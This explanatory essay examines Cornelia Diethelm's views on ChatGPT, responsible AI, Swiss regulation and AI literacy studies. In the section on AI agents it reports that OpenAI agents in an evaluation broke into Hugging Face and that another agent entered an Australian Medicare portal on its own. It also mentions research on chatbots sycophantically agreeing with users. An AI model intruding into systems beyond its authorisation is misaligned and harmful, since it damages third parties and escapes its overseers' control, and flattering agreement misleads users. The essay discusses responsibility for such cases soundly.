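# Cornelia Diethelm on generative AI and ChatGPT in Swiss public debate

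## Who Cornelia Diethelm is and how ChatGPT changed the Swiss debate

Cornelia Diethelm founded the Centre for Digital Responsibility, a Swiss think tank for digital ethics, and lectures at the Hochschule für Wirtschaft Zürich (HWZ), a business school in Zurich. Digital ethics is the study of what people and organisations should and should not do with data and digital technology. When Diethelm entered the field, it dealt mostly with customer data and automated decisions. Much of it now concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022.

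According to Vontobel's *Machine* (2019), a short profile from the Swiss bank, Diethelm studied politics, business administration and economics at the University of Bern and later took two further master's degrees, in corporate communications and in digital business. She set up the centre in early 2018 as her own company. The bank calls it the first Swiss think tank for digital ethics.

Diethelm's think tank has also been a consultancy. She told Surber (2020), in *Digital Ethics*, that it supported companies and organisations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with a monthly trend report, an annual conference named Shift, talks, expert opinions and consulting. Nicolas Zahn of the Swiss Digital Initiative, which awards a trust label to digital services, called Shift the leading Swiss conference on digital ethics. Zahn (2022), in *Shift 2022*, was not a neutral source, since he was reporting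 on a session that his own organisation had helped to host there.

By early 2026, *Cornelia Diethelm*, a speaker's page for the personnel management event HR Festival, also listed her as owner and managing director of Shifting Society AG. So she earns money from advice and training on the questions she comments on in public. This gives her a view of how firms actually bring AI into their work, which few academic ethicists have, but she also gains when a company decides it needs an ethics guideline or a staff course. Both are relevant when she recommends such guidelines or courses.

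Her longest text is *Digitale Ethik* (2019), a 26-page white paper for HWZ that she wrote with Peter Sennhauser of the firm Swissreporter. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, included her chapter on corporate ethics boards in *Unternehmensverantwortung im digitalen Wandel* (2020), a volume on what companies owe society as they digitise.

### The course at HWZ

The 2019 white paper already lists Diethelm as head of a course at HWZ, and in January 2020 she told Surber she was pleased to be in charge of a new course and a seminar on digital ethics there. The course leads to a Certificate of Advanced Studies, a Swiss qualification for people who have a job and usually a degree. HWZ's *CAS Digital Ethics*, an undated factsheet, describes one semester from February to June, with 18 days of teaching on Fridays and Saturdays, for 15 ECTS credits. At the usual 25 to 30 hours of work per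 credit, that is around 400 hours. Students can keep a full-time job. They write a thesis, sit an oral examination and then hand in a reflection on the thesis.

HWZ aimed the course at decision-makers, project leaders and the staff who advise them. It promised to teach them to spot ethical problems in new technology, develop solutions and apply them in their own companies. The school argued for the course largely on commercial grounds, saying that customers do not accept everything that is technically possible, and that intrusions into privacy, opaque business models and discriminatory automated decisions create mistrust of the companies responsible. Students were meant to learn which digital possibilities to use, and which to give up because they conflict with values such as fairness and self-determination.

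The factsheet lists Diethelm as head of the course, but it is unclear whether she still holds the post in late 2026. A 2026 interview with her in the Swiss IT trade magazine Netzwoche, *Wo Responsible AI heute noch zu kurz greift* ("Where responsible AI still falls short today"), introduces her only as a lecturer at the school.

ChatGPT has also come up in the work of the course's graduates. In HWZ's *From the CAS thesis to a pilot project against bullying* (2026), the graduate Christine Jauch says her thesis began as an idea for an AI assistant for bullied children. She had noticed that children and teenagers were increasingly using ChatGPT as a psychological adviser. She took this as a sign of real need, but one that raised critical questions. Building her own chatbot would have cost more than she had, and she ended up running a workshop with flipcharts for a sixth-year class.

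### How a chatbot produces text

A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Rico Sennrich, a professor of computational linguistics, explained the principle at a University of Zurich panel in March 2023, according to the university's own account, Hegelbach's *ChatGPT opened our eyes*. He began with a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon invented in 1951, in which players try to work out the next letter or word of a hidden sentence. After "dogs", for example, "bark" is more likely than "meow". A language model makes such predictions automatically. In training, software adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, a program loosely modelled on nerve cells, until its predictions fit an immense quantity of text from the internet and digitised books. In use, the model gives every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word) a probability.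 The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text.

Nothing in that loop checks the sentence against the facts. When the training text answers a question the same way thousands of times, the most likely continuation is usually true. For example, the model continues "The Swiss parliament meets in" with "Bern". But suppose someone asks who heads a particular certificate course in Zurich this semester. The training text may contain one outdated mention, or none. The model can still produce a name in a well-formed sentence, because sentences of that kind have a name in that place. The patterns behind good grammar and a confident tone recur throughout the training text, while a rare fact may appear only once, so fluent text can be false and readers cannot judge its accuracy by its style.

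Sennrich said the model "cannot distinguish between fact and fiction". Stefan Joller, who was head of research at HWZ, said in Buerdel's *Chatbots an Hochschulen* (2023) that chatbots are eloquent and their answers sound good even when the content is wrong.

Sennrich was describing the technology of early 2023. Chatbots can now search the web, run calculations and work through intermediate steps before they answer, and companies train them further on examples of good and bad answers. All of this catches many errors, but the text still comes from the same kind of prediction, and a wrong answer still reads much like a right one.

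### What the Swiss worried about, before and after

In the Netzwoche interview, published on 14 October 2026, Diethelm remarked on how fast the focus of public discussion moves. She said that discrimination, manipulation and surveillance were among the top subjects before ChatGPT launched. Now, she said, the dominant questions were how job profiles are changing, how people can avoid handing over their judgement (*Urteilskraft*, the ability to assess a matter for oneself) to a machine, and how AI agents can be made safe. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using other software, with little human direction.

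This recollection is only a few sentences long, and she cited no survey or count of articles for it. Her own earlier work supports the first half, at least for the circles she moved in. The 2019 white paper contains many examples of discrimination, manipulation and surveillance. Diethelm and Sennhauser write that Amazon had to stop a program for rating job applicants because it marked down female attributes, having learned from data on the company's existing workforce, where women were a minority. They describe an airline that quotes a higher fare to a traveller who has an expensive computer and has just been looking at luxury hotels. They also report that PostFinance and the telecoms company Swisscom computed voiceprints from customers' recorded calls, and that only eight per cent of customers opted out.

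The paper also included generative AI, as a curiosity. It opens with a portrait that three young Frenchmen made with an AI program and sold at Christie's in New York for 432,500 dollars in October 2018. Diethelm and Sennhauser were interested in the question of authorship, because a young American programmer had written the software the three used. Like almost everyone outside the field in 2019, they did not foresee software that would draft anybody's letters and homework.

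The worry about judgement is older than Diethelm's before-and-after account suggests. In 2019 she and Sennhauser were already asking where it makes sense to hand responsibility to a machine. Their main example was the Swedish town of Trelleborg, where an algorithm had been deciding since 2017 who received social assistance, without the citizens' knowledge. In that case a public authority handed over decisions about other people, whereas any employee or pupil can hand some of their own thinking to ChatGPT several times a day, without anyone having to buy or approve a system first. That difference probably explains much of why the question moved from specialist papers into general conversation.

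The debate did not change immediately. At the Zurich panel of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the speakers discussed teaching, and the mood was mostly cheerful. They agreed that students should use the tool. Noah Bubenhofer, a professor of German linguistics, thought it no different from a spelling checker or a calculator, and said he gave it 30-page papers to get an abstract. Sarah Ebling, a computational linguist, thought it could help people who struggle to type. Thomas Hidber, who ran the university's teaching development, wanted new kinds of exams with oral elements, such as debates, that would let lecturers see how a paper came about. The critical questions Hegelbach records about student essays concerned plagiarism and authorship, and were similar to those Diethelm and Sennhauser had asked about the portrait.

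Hegelbach's report covers only one of Diethelm's three concerns of 2026, judgement, and does not mention changing jobs or AI agents. Judgement appears in a mild form, as students' ability to decide when to use ChatGPT and when a search engine, a book or a database would serve better. The calculator comparison looks weaker in hindsight. Users of a working calculator can stop checking its answers because it does not return plausible wrong sums, and Sennrich had explained that same evening why nobody could do this with ChatGPT. Still, these were academics at an event about teaching and research, so their agenda is poor evidence of what the wider Swiss public feared at the time.

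HWZ was similarly relaxed and did not want a general ban. According to Buerdel, the school invited students and lecturers to use ChatGPT actively for a trial period in 2023 and planned to evaluate the results that autumn. Joller's main reservation was about fairness, because stronger students tend to get better results from such tools, which could widen the gap between them and weaker students.

Diethelm's own conference was slower to take up the new subject. SocietyByte's *Digital & AI Literacy as a Pillar of Digital Responsibility* (2 May 2023), a report on that year's Shift conference by the Swiss professor Sarah Degallier Rochat, covers websites that trick visitors into a purchase, bots and trolls that distort political debate, and software that recognises voices and faces. It does not mention ChatGPT. The report is one visitor's selection, and organisers settle conference programmes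 months ahead. Even so, manipulation and surveillance were still the main topics at a leading Swiss meeting on digital ethics half a year after ChatGPT's launch, so Diethelm's "before" and "after" overlapped for some time.

By October 2026 the tone of the debate had become more negative. A week after its interview with Diethelm, Netzwoche published *Wie Bevölkerung, Unternehmen und Politik die KI-Zukunft gestalten können* (2026), a conversation with Karsten Donnay, professor of digital democracy at the University of Zurich. It starts from a conflict between companies, which are busy reorganising around AI, and large parts of the population, who reject a future in which AI is everywhere. The public's objection is more basic than anything on Diethelm's list, because it is about how much AI there should be, while her three questions are about how to live with AI that is already in the office.

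Donnay spoke about how these two visions of the future can be reconciled and the part politics plays in that. He called technology neutral at first and said that what matters is how people use, shape and limit it. He thought AI was probably the most fundamental social upheaval since the smartphone, and said that industry had set the pace. He believed society still had to discuss which uses it wants. His interviewer objected that many people were already having that discussion.

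Diethelm has held a view close to Donnay's for years. "Technologies are not good or evil", she and Sennhauser wrote in 2019, because in the end people decide what to do with them. In 2026 she told Netzwoche that she still saw AI as a technology whose use people must decide on. Her sense of what is urgent had changed, and she now stressed AI literacy above all, a basic grasp of how AI works and where it fails. The Amazon case in her own white paper is a little hard to square with the idea of neutral technology, since presumably nobody at Amazon decided to mark women down. She could reply that people chose the data and chose to trust the result. According to the white paper, the debate about values was long since open in 2019, but seven years later Donnay was still waiting for it to happen.

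The older subjects have not gone away. Diethelm was due to speak at the HR Festival on 25 March, apparently in 2026, under the title "Discrimination, Black Box, False Promises: Why AI Quickly Becomes a Risk". The white paper had also criticised black boxes, which are systems whose reasons nobody can trace. Discrimination still came first in a talk for personnel managers, who use AI to sort job applications. Her account of October 2026 therefore describes where public attention went and gives no reason to think that the earlier problems were solved.

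### How much of her view is on record

Diethelm's only substantial statement on generative AI that is easy to find is the Netzwoche interview of October 2026. The white paper and the conversation with Surber both predate ChatGPT. The only dated source found for the period from November 2022 to the end of 2025 is the SocietyByte report, in which she discusses people analytics, the analysis of data on a company's own employees. She observed that Amazon and Swiss Post, though both in logistics, go about it quite differently, and she attributed the difference to corporate culture.

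Swiss newspapers and broadcasters may well have more material from those three years, but until someone collects it, Diethelm's first reaction to ChatGPT remains unknown. Her remarks from 2026 don't show whether she was as cheerful as the Zurich panel or much more wary.

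## Responsibility for AI in companies and public services

Responsible AI is the practice of choosing, building and using AI so that someone can justify its effects on people and is accountable for them. Diethelm gave Netzwoche a brief account of it in October 2026, starting from her long-held view that people must decide what to do with the technology. Responsibility begins when someone decides which problem an AI system should solve, well before anyone picks a model or a supplier. Whatever the system then does, people remain responsible for the result and for any harm. A company should therefore build up its own knowledge of AI and have an ethical guideline for it. Diethelm drew this last conclusion herself, but the order of the other claims is a reconstruction.

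The case for in-house knowledge is strong. A manager who has to answer for a system's results must be able to judge them, and a company that buys in all its expertise can only repeat what the supplier told it. The case for a guideline is weaker. A guideline may make people think before they act, but a firm might change more by naming one person who must approve each new use of AI. Diethelm would probably agree, since she complained in the same interview that fine documents are quickly written.

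Diethelm's starting point, that people decide about AI, is hard to deny, but some people have far less choice than others. A school, for example, decides very little when its office software gains an AI assistant overnight. Angela Müller, a prominent advocate of AI regulation, heads the Zurich organisation AlgorithmWatch. In June 2026 she told Heimann, in *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»* ("AI is not an unstoppable force of nature"), that public authorities, schools, media and companies can hardly avoid the tools and cloud services of a few very rich technology firms.

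Even the heads of AI companies seem to feel constrained. The Swiss journalist Matthias Zehnder (2026) reported in *#Verantwortungslücke 6* ("Responsibility gap 6") that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown and a temporary moratorium on training the next generation of models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Amodei presumably wanted coordination because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Somebody always decides, as Diethelm says, but the person who later has to answer for the result may have had little say in the decision.

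### Which problem AI should solve

Diethelm thinks people often underestimate how much the choice of problem matters. She said AI cannot solve the lack of resources in schools and health care or remove the need for social contact. This idea comes from her earlier work on data. Surber quotes her advice in the newspaper Handelszeitung that companies should ask what they will and will not do with their data.

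Taken literally, her claim about resources is correct, because software does not train nurses or hire teachers. But a shortage depends on the amount of work as well as the number of people to do it. If ten nurses on a ward each spend two hours of an eight-hour shift on records, a program that halves this time frees ten working hours a day, a little more than one full shift. AI eases the shortage if the hospital uses those hours for patients, but if it cuts a post instead, it lowers its wage bill and patients gain nothing. By asking Diethelm's question about which problem a system should solve, the hospital can distinguish between these outcomes before it signs a contract.

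The harder objection is that imperfect help may be better than none. For a pupil whose parents cannot pay for a tutor, or a lonely person awake at two in the morning, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. Someone who judges the chatbot against an ideal teacher or friend is making the wrong comparison, and may take away the only help available.

Diethelm can answer part of this. She denied only that AI removes these needs, so she can accept that it may relieve them. She could add that the alternative to AI is rarely fixed at "nothing", because a school board that has bought a cheap tutoring program finds it easier to leave a teaching post vacant. Bad help can also be worse than none, for instance when a child in distress takes a wrong answer seriously.

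The ethicist Peter G. Kirchschläger, a visiting professor at ETH Zurich, gave a further reason for suspicion where loneliness is concerned. In *Ethiker Kirchschläger*, a November 2026 interview with the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, he said that technology companies design systems to tie people to their screens, partly by giving the impression of an emotional bond. A company that earns money this way has little reason to want its lonely customers to find friends.

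The objection still holds when the help is reliable, replaces nobody and is wanted by the person who gets it. Only evidence about actual pupils and patients could show how common such cases are, and Diethelm gave no figures with her examples.

The choice of problem matters even more in public services, because citizens cannot switch to another provider. According to Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026), the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, wants to automate more of the consultations between federal offices, the review of individual cases, and back-office work. Inside IT's *Bund beschleunigt Verwaltungsprozesse mit KI* (2026) reports that the Federal Council has also adopted guidelines for this.

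The stated aim is efficiency. That seems reasonable for consultations between offices, where a poor summary mostly wastes officials' time. But someone waiting for a decision on a benefit or a permit cares even more that it is right than that it comes soon. An office that measures only how many cases it closes per day could meet its target while serving these people worse.

### When an AI agent does the damage

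Diethelm's claim that people remain responsible is harder to apply to AI agents, which choose many of their own steps, than to tools that do what their users ask. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR, in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Two months later, Zehnder (2026), in *#Verantwortungslücke 7*, reported that another OpenAI agent had got into the Australian health authorities' Medicare statistics portal on its own.

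Nobody in this debate thinks AI agents themselves can be held responsible for what they do. Kirchschläger told Kathpress that responsibility depends on freedom, which technical systems do not have. After an accident with a self-driving car, for example, he said one must look for the responsible people, companies and institutions. Economiesuisse, the umbrella organisation of Swiss business, pointed out in *KI in der Schweiz* (2023) that an AI system has no legal capacity and so cannot be liable.

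This leaves open which people are responsible, and "we humans" is too large a group to hold accountable. Zehnder wrote a series of weekly columns about such gaps in responsibility. He accused the big AI companies of pretending to know nothing when their agents break into other people's servers, and of distancing themselves from their machines by ascribing consciousness or even a will to them. He added that responsibility fragments because so many parties are involved, and that users end up bearing all of it.

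In the Hugging Face case, responsibility lies fairly clearly with OpenAI, which built the agents, ran the evaluation and set the conditions, with no customer or employer in between. According to the Los Angeles Times, in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (November 2026), the state argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. This argument applies Diethelm's principle well, because if the company should have foreseen that the agents might attack, it doesn't matter that no employee told them to.

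Ordinary business use is less clear. Suppose a small firm lets an agent pay its invoices, and the agent pays a forged one. The employee started the program, the employer gave it access to the bank account, and the developer trained it. The employer should bear most of the responsibility because it chose the task, set the limits and keeps the savings. The developer should be responsible for weaknesses that it knew about, or should have found, and that a customer could not detect. The employee should be responsible only for ignoring a warning that they could understand and had time to act on. An employer that tells its staff to "check everything" but gives them two hundred payments an hour is still responsible, whatever its guideline says.

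Swiss law gives only partial guidance. Economiesuisse uses the example of a robot mower that cuts down the neighbour's flowers. The neighbour claims compensation from the owner, who then turns to the manufacturer. A lot depends on whether the robot had a defective part or made a bad choice between alternatives. That distinction is hard to draw with a language model, because the same training produces both good and bad choices and there is no defective part to identify. Economiesuisse, which generally sees little need for new law, conceded that it was unclear whether AI systems fall under the Product Liability Act at all, and that lawmakers should look seriously at questions such as the burden of proof.

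Kirchschläger warned against placing all the responsibility on individual users, and Zehnder thought that moralising about personal responsibility helps nobody. This criticism largely doesn't apply to Diethelm, because she directs her demands for knowledge and guidelines at companies. But Kirchschläger also noted that even researchers often cannot trace how an AI system arrived at a result, and no company will know more about a model's inner workings than these researchers do. A firm can still use in-house knowledge to decide which tasks it should not hand over to AI, and how much money an agent may move before a person has to approve the payment.

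### From the document to the practice

When Netzwoche asked where claims about responsible AI were furthest from reality, Diethelm said that companies often don't take the time to assess a new use of AI as a whole. This shows when customers get false answers, or when recruitment procedures screen out well-qualified people. She named no companies. *Responsible AI*, a summary by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), supports her view. Manuel Kugler, who manages the academy's AI programme, finds that there is plenty of guidance, from the EU's AI Act to companies' own principles, but that nobody has translated it into concrete terms. An IT specialist who has to introduce a new system may not know what "transparency" requires them to do.

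Of Diethelm's two cases, errors in recruitment are harder to notice than false answers to customers. A customer who gets a false answer about a cancellation period will often find out when the company refuses the refund, and can then complain. A rejected applicant usually does not find out about an error, and neither does the company, because it only meets the people it invited. Errors in recruitment can therefore continue for years unless somebody looks for them.

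This invented example shows what Diethelm's argument would require, from the choice of problem to redress. An insurer in Bern receives 400 applications for five posts in its claims department, and the personnel office wants software to sort them. The company first has to ask, as Diethelm does, which problem the software should solve. The advertisement may have been so vague that it attracted everybody, in which case a clearer text would solve the problem without AI. In this example, the company rewrites the advertisement and still gets 400 applications.

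The company now assesses its use of the program as a whole, including the people it affects. It writes down which criteria matter for the job, makes the head of personnel responsible for the results, and asks the supplier what data the program learned from. The program then recommends 100 applicants and rejects 300. Before the company sends any letters, two recruiters read a random sample of 60 rejected applications without knowing that the program rejected them. They would have invited six of these applicants.

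Six out of 60 is ten per cent, which suggests that about 30 of the 300 rejected applicants were good enough. If 50 of the 100 recommended applicants are also good enough, the program has missed 30 out of 80 suitable people, more than a third. The sample is small, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 60, but even 12 is a reason to stop. The recruiters look at the six again and see that all had gaps in their careers, mostly because they had been raising children.

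To correct the mistake, the company has people reread all 300 applications and invite the applicants the program wrongly rejected. It then has the supplier remove the criterion, or stops using the program. If the letters have already gone out, it writes to the applicants and admits the mistake. An ethical guideline would have helped here only if it had required the sample and given somebody the power to stop the program.

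The recruiters' judgments are an imperfect standard too. Economiesuisse argues that well-trained AI can be less prejudiced than people and can reveal unequal treatment in their past decisions. In the example, both readers might dislike career changers, and the sample would then miss that bias. This is a reason to check the recruiters too, perhaps with software, but it does not make bias in the program acceptable.

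### Voluntary commitments or law

In 2020 Diethelm was fairly optimistic that companies would act of their own accord. She told Surber that voluntary commitments work much faster against unethical business practices and are much more efficient in many areas. She warned of ethics washing, which means publishing ethical principles to look good without changing what the organisation does. She said this destroys trust and naturally leads to regulation. She wanted companies to implement their guidelines quickly and to have a culture in which staff can discuss sensitive topics. She ultimately cared about the result, such as whether a company respects privacy and non-discrimination even while it is developing a product.

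She was also convinced that external ethics boards benefit any company, because outsiders bring additional knowledge and are not bound by its internal logic. In the insurer's case, an outsider might well have been the first to ask why a career gap should count against a claims handler. But a board can also become part of the ethics washing if the company picks its members, decides what they see and can ignore their advice. Those powers affect a board's usefulness more than whether it is external.

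Kirchschläger shares Diethelm's dislike of ethics washing but not her confidence in voluntary action. He told Kathpress that self-commitment is insufficient because power needs control and the companies' actions do not match their promises. He said internal discussions at Meta that had become public showed that the company knew its platforms harmed young people and did nothing about it. He wants an agency at the United Nations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set rules, monitor compliance and punish violations.

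The two are partly talking about different kinds of companies. A Swiss insurer depends on its reputation, and customers who feel cheated can leave, so a voluntary commitment has some force. It has much less force at a global platform that people can hardly avoid. Even at the insurer, the commitment protects customers better than job applicants, who have no contract to cancel and rarely learn what happened to them. Recruitment is therefore a weakness in the view Diethelm held in 2020.

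Economiesuisse would say that existing law already protects the applicants. In December 2023 it argued that current law nearly always provides an adequate remedy, that lawmakers should close gaps as they appear, and that Switzerland should reject a special AI law, especially one modelled on the EU's. It cited the Data Protection Act, the Gender Equality Act and the protection of personality rights in private law.

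These laws do help. Article 21 of the Data Protection Act generally requires a company to tell people about an important decision left entirely to a machine, and to let them ask for a human review. But if a recruiter clicks "confirm" under 300 rejections, the company can argue that a human decided. The laws also mostly give rights to people who already know that something went wrong. An applicant who wants to use the Gender Equality Act, for example, must first suspect discrimination.

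Müller wants to intervene earlier. She told Heimann that AI companies should have to meet conditions before their products reach the market, and that those who deploy AI should have to meet conditions as well. That could make the sample of rejected applications mandatory for the insurer. It would also cost money at firms whose software works well, which is roughly what economiesuisse fears when it warns of premature or excessive regulation. Müller has the better argument for systems that sort people without their knowledge, because complaints will not reveal the errors.

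Switzerland still has no general AI law in December 2026. The Federal Council took note of the progress so far on 28 October. According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), the government is preparing binding measures to implement the Council of Europe's convention on AI and plans to supplement them with guidelines and voluntary commitments. It also wants a survey of where public authorities use AI and what risks arise. The binding measures should go out for consultation in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*. Cantons, parties and associations will comment on the draft before parliament debates the bill, so binding rules are probably years away.

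A separate bill on online platforms is further along. The Federal Council added AI platforms to it after the consultation, according to a later update to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will mehr Jugendschutz in geplanter Plattformregulierung* (2023). The business magazine Bilanz called for the government to be stricter in *Plattformregulierung* (2026). The government is also cautious about acting on the most severe risks. The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 other members of parliament wanted it to use the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva to start work on a binding international agreement. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the Federal Council rejected the motion, though it partly shares the concern.

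It is unclear whether Diethelm supports the federal plan. Her 2020 remarks would fit the voluntary part of it. She also said then that regulation follows when companies squander trust, but she was describing what tends to happen and did not say she wanted regulation.

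## AI literacy, false answers and labelling

Diethelm told Netzwoche that contact with people from many industries and backgrounds had convinced her that AI literacy and critical thinking matter more than ever, for both managers and employees. She argued that people who do not know roughly how AI works either trust its results too much or use it where it is unsuitable.

Her conclusion follows only if knowledge and critical thinking correct these two mistakes. She gave no argument that they do, and this is the step most open to doubt. Someone can know that chatbots invent things and still paste an unchecked answer into an email.

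The two mistakes tend to occur at different levels of a company. Employees mostly decide how far to trust a particular answer, while managers decide where the company uses AI. A manager who believes a chatbot looks up its answers in a database may use it to handle complaints about medical bills, and careful staff can do little about that afterwards. This is a good reason to include managers in the training, which they may skip because they rarely use the tools themselves.

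AI literacy also differs from prompting skill, the ability to word a request so that the chatbot returns something useful. An employee who gets a polished market analysis at the first attempt is good at prompting. She needs literacy to know that the chatbot may have invented some of the figures, and judgement to tell whether the analysis makes sense for her company. Judgement is the hardest of the three to teach in a course, because it depends on knowing the subject. A course that covers only prompting might even increase over-trust, since better requests produce better-looking answers.

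### How far people trust wrong answers

Two researchers at the Wharton School, an American business school, have measured over-trust directly. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". The school's summary, Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), describes three experiments in which more than 1,300 participants solved puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

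Some participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Participants who consulted it scored 25 percentage points higher than people without AI when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted 93 per cent of the correct answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Anyone can check the answers to these puzzles with a little arithmetic. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong.

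Real chatbots are wrong much less often on puzzles like these than the chatbot in the experiment, which affects what can be concluded from it. On these figures, asking the chatbot helps on average if it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, the point at which the gains (25 × 0.375) equal the losses (15 × 0.625). A good chatbot easily exceeds that on most everyday questions. Shaw and Nave accept that it can be rational to defer to AI on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

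An average error rate treats all mistakes as equal, but a wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong answer to a puzzle. A more reliable chatbot also gives its users less practice at spotting errors. If an office worker asks 40 questions a day and one answer in a hundred is wrong, checking all 200 answers in a working week would turn up two errors. Most people would stop checking. So Diethelm may be right that AI literacy matters more than ever, even if AI makes fewer mistakes than ever, but she would need to say which answers people should check.

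Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who reasoned well and enjoyed thinking problems through were more likely to object. This fits Diethelm's pairing of literacy with critical thinking. It is only a correlation, though, and a two-day course may not make anyone enjoy thinking problems through.

### Whether AI literacy reduces over-trust

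*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) sets out the usual theory that students who know more about AI use it just as much but spend more of their effort verifying and evaluating its output.

The best-known evidence against this is *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 246 Americans tackled 20 logic problems from the US law school entrance test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once per problem. They solved 13 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. Those who rated their technical knowledge of AI higher overestimated their results more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, put it strongly in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

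That is more than the data can support. The correlation between technical knowledge and overestimation was about 0.2, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, so differences in knowledge account for only about four per cent of the differences in overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution because the correlations are small. They also measured literacy by having participants rate their own in a questionnaire after the task. People who think highly of themselves will tend to rate both their logic and their knowledge of AI highly, which would produce the same correlation even if real knowledge had no effect. Self-ratings are a known weakness in this field. The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?* reports that researchers at Monash University in Australia, who developed a proper test of AI literacy, found that students overestimate their ability to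 work with these tools.

The second experiment by Fernandes and colleagues also weakens the idea that AI causes the overconfidence. The 207 people who worked without AI solved an average of 9.7 problems and believed they had solved 13.6, while the 245 people with ChatGPT solved 13.3 and believed they had solved 17.1. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four problems.

Diethelm fears that people overrate the machine, which is not quite the same as overrating themselves. Participants in the first experiment did this too, guessing afterwards that ChatGPT alone would have solved almost 18 of the 20 problems, when on average it solved fewer than 14. In addition, 59 per cent described using it in ways that the researchers classed as showing a high level of trust, such as copying in the question and taking the answer. This supports Diethelm's claim that over-trust is common, but leaves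 open whether ignorance causes it.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers teach people something and then observe what they do. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, which included practice in evaluating answers. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

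The pupils from the workshop accepted 52 per cent of the poor prompts, against 67 per cent in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent in the other group. They were also better at judging whether an answer was correct, and their final answers were slightly better. The pupils' self-ratings did not reliably predict their behaviour, which is another reason to discount the self-ratings in the law-school experiments.

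This is encouraging for schools because two hours is very little teaching time. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. Nobody knows whether the effect lasted beyond two days. Clerc and colleagues also did not test whether pupils check answers against outside sources or decide against using AI at all. The evidence for literacy therefore covers over-trust but not Diethelm's other mistake, using AI where it does not belong.

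Two other training experiments had more mixed results. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned how a language model works by playing the part of one in training. They then rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group of 133 rated theirs. But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because the control group's material also discussed the limits of AI. Learning how a model works seems to have lowered trust little more than a plain warning did. Lower trust is not always an improvement, because people can also reject correct answers.

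In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied how chatbots tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sixty people ranked items by their importance for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After users were trained in prompting, the assistant copied fewer of their mistakes, but the problem remained. The researchers doubt that literacy and prompting are enough without changes to the systems themselves.

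Diethelm could reply that a person may know about AI without having the habit of checking it, and that she asked for critical thinking as well as knowledge. The evidence fits this reply well. A *Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally makes people check. Teaching people about neural networks does not restore that feeling. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, participants overrode many more of the chatbot's errors when they were rewarded for accuracy and received immediate feedback on each answer. Fernandes and colleagues offered money for accurate self-assessment without such feedback, and their participants remained overconfident. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that people need to find out when they have been wrong.

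*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, reports that feedback reduced how much participants handed over to the AI. However, participants who received feedback predicted their own test scores no more accurately than those who did not.

None of these experiments tested employees doing their own work, where feedback is often slow or missing. A company that takes Diethelm's advice could provide that feedback, for example by showing customer service staff every Monday which of last week's AI-drafted replies were false. This would probably help staff more than a second course on how language models work.

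### Checking a plausible but false answer

An invented example shows what a check involves. A woman in Zurich has worked for a private company for two and a half years and wants to leave. Her contract does not mention a notice period, so on 3 March she asks a chatbot in German how much notice she must give. It replies that the legal period is four weeks, ending on the fifteenth or the last day of a month. By that rule she could leave on 31 March, so she is about to promise her new employer that she will start on 1 April.

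The answer is correct in Germany but wrong in Switzerland, and its wording does not reveal the error. The German-language text used to train a model contains the German rule far more often than the Swiss one, because Germany has about nine times as many people as Switzerland.

If she asks the chatbot whether it is sure, it may correct itself or repeat the rule, and she cannot tell which reply to believe. It is better to ask for the exact article of law. The chatbot names section 622 of the BGB, the German civil code, and she sees that it is the wrong country's law. She opens the Swiss Code of Obligations on the federal government's website. Article 335c sets a notice period of two months, running to the end of a month, for the second to the ninth year of service. Her last day is therefore 31 May, two months later than the chatbot's answer implied.

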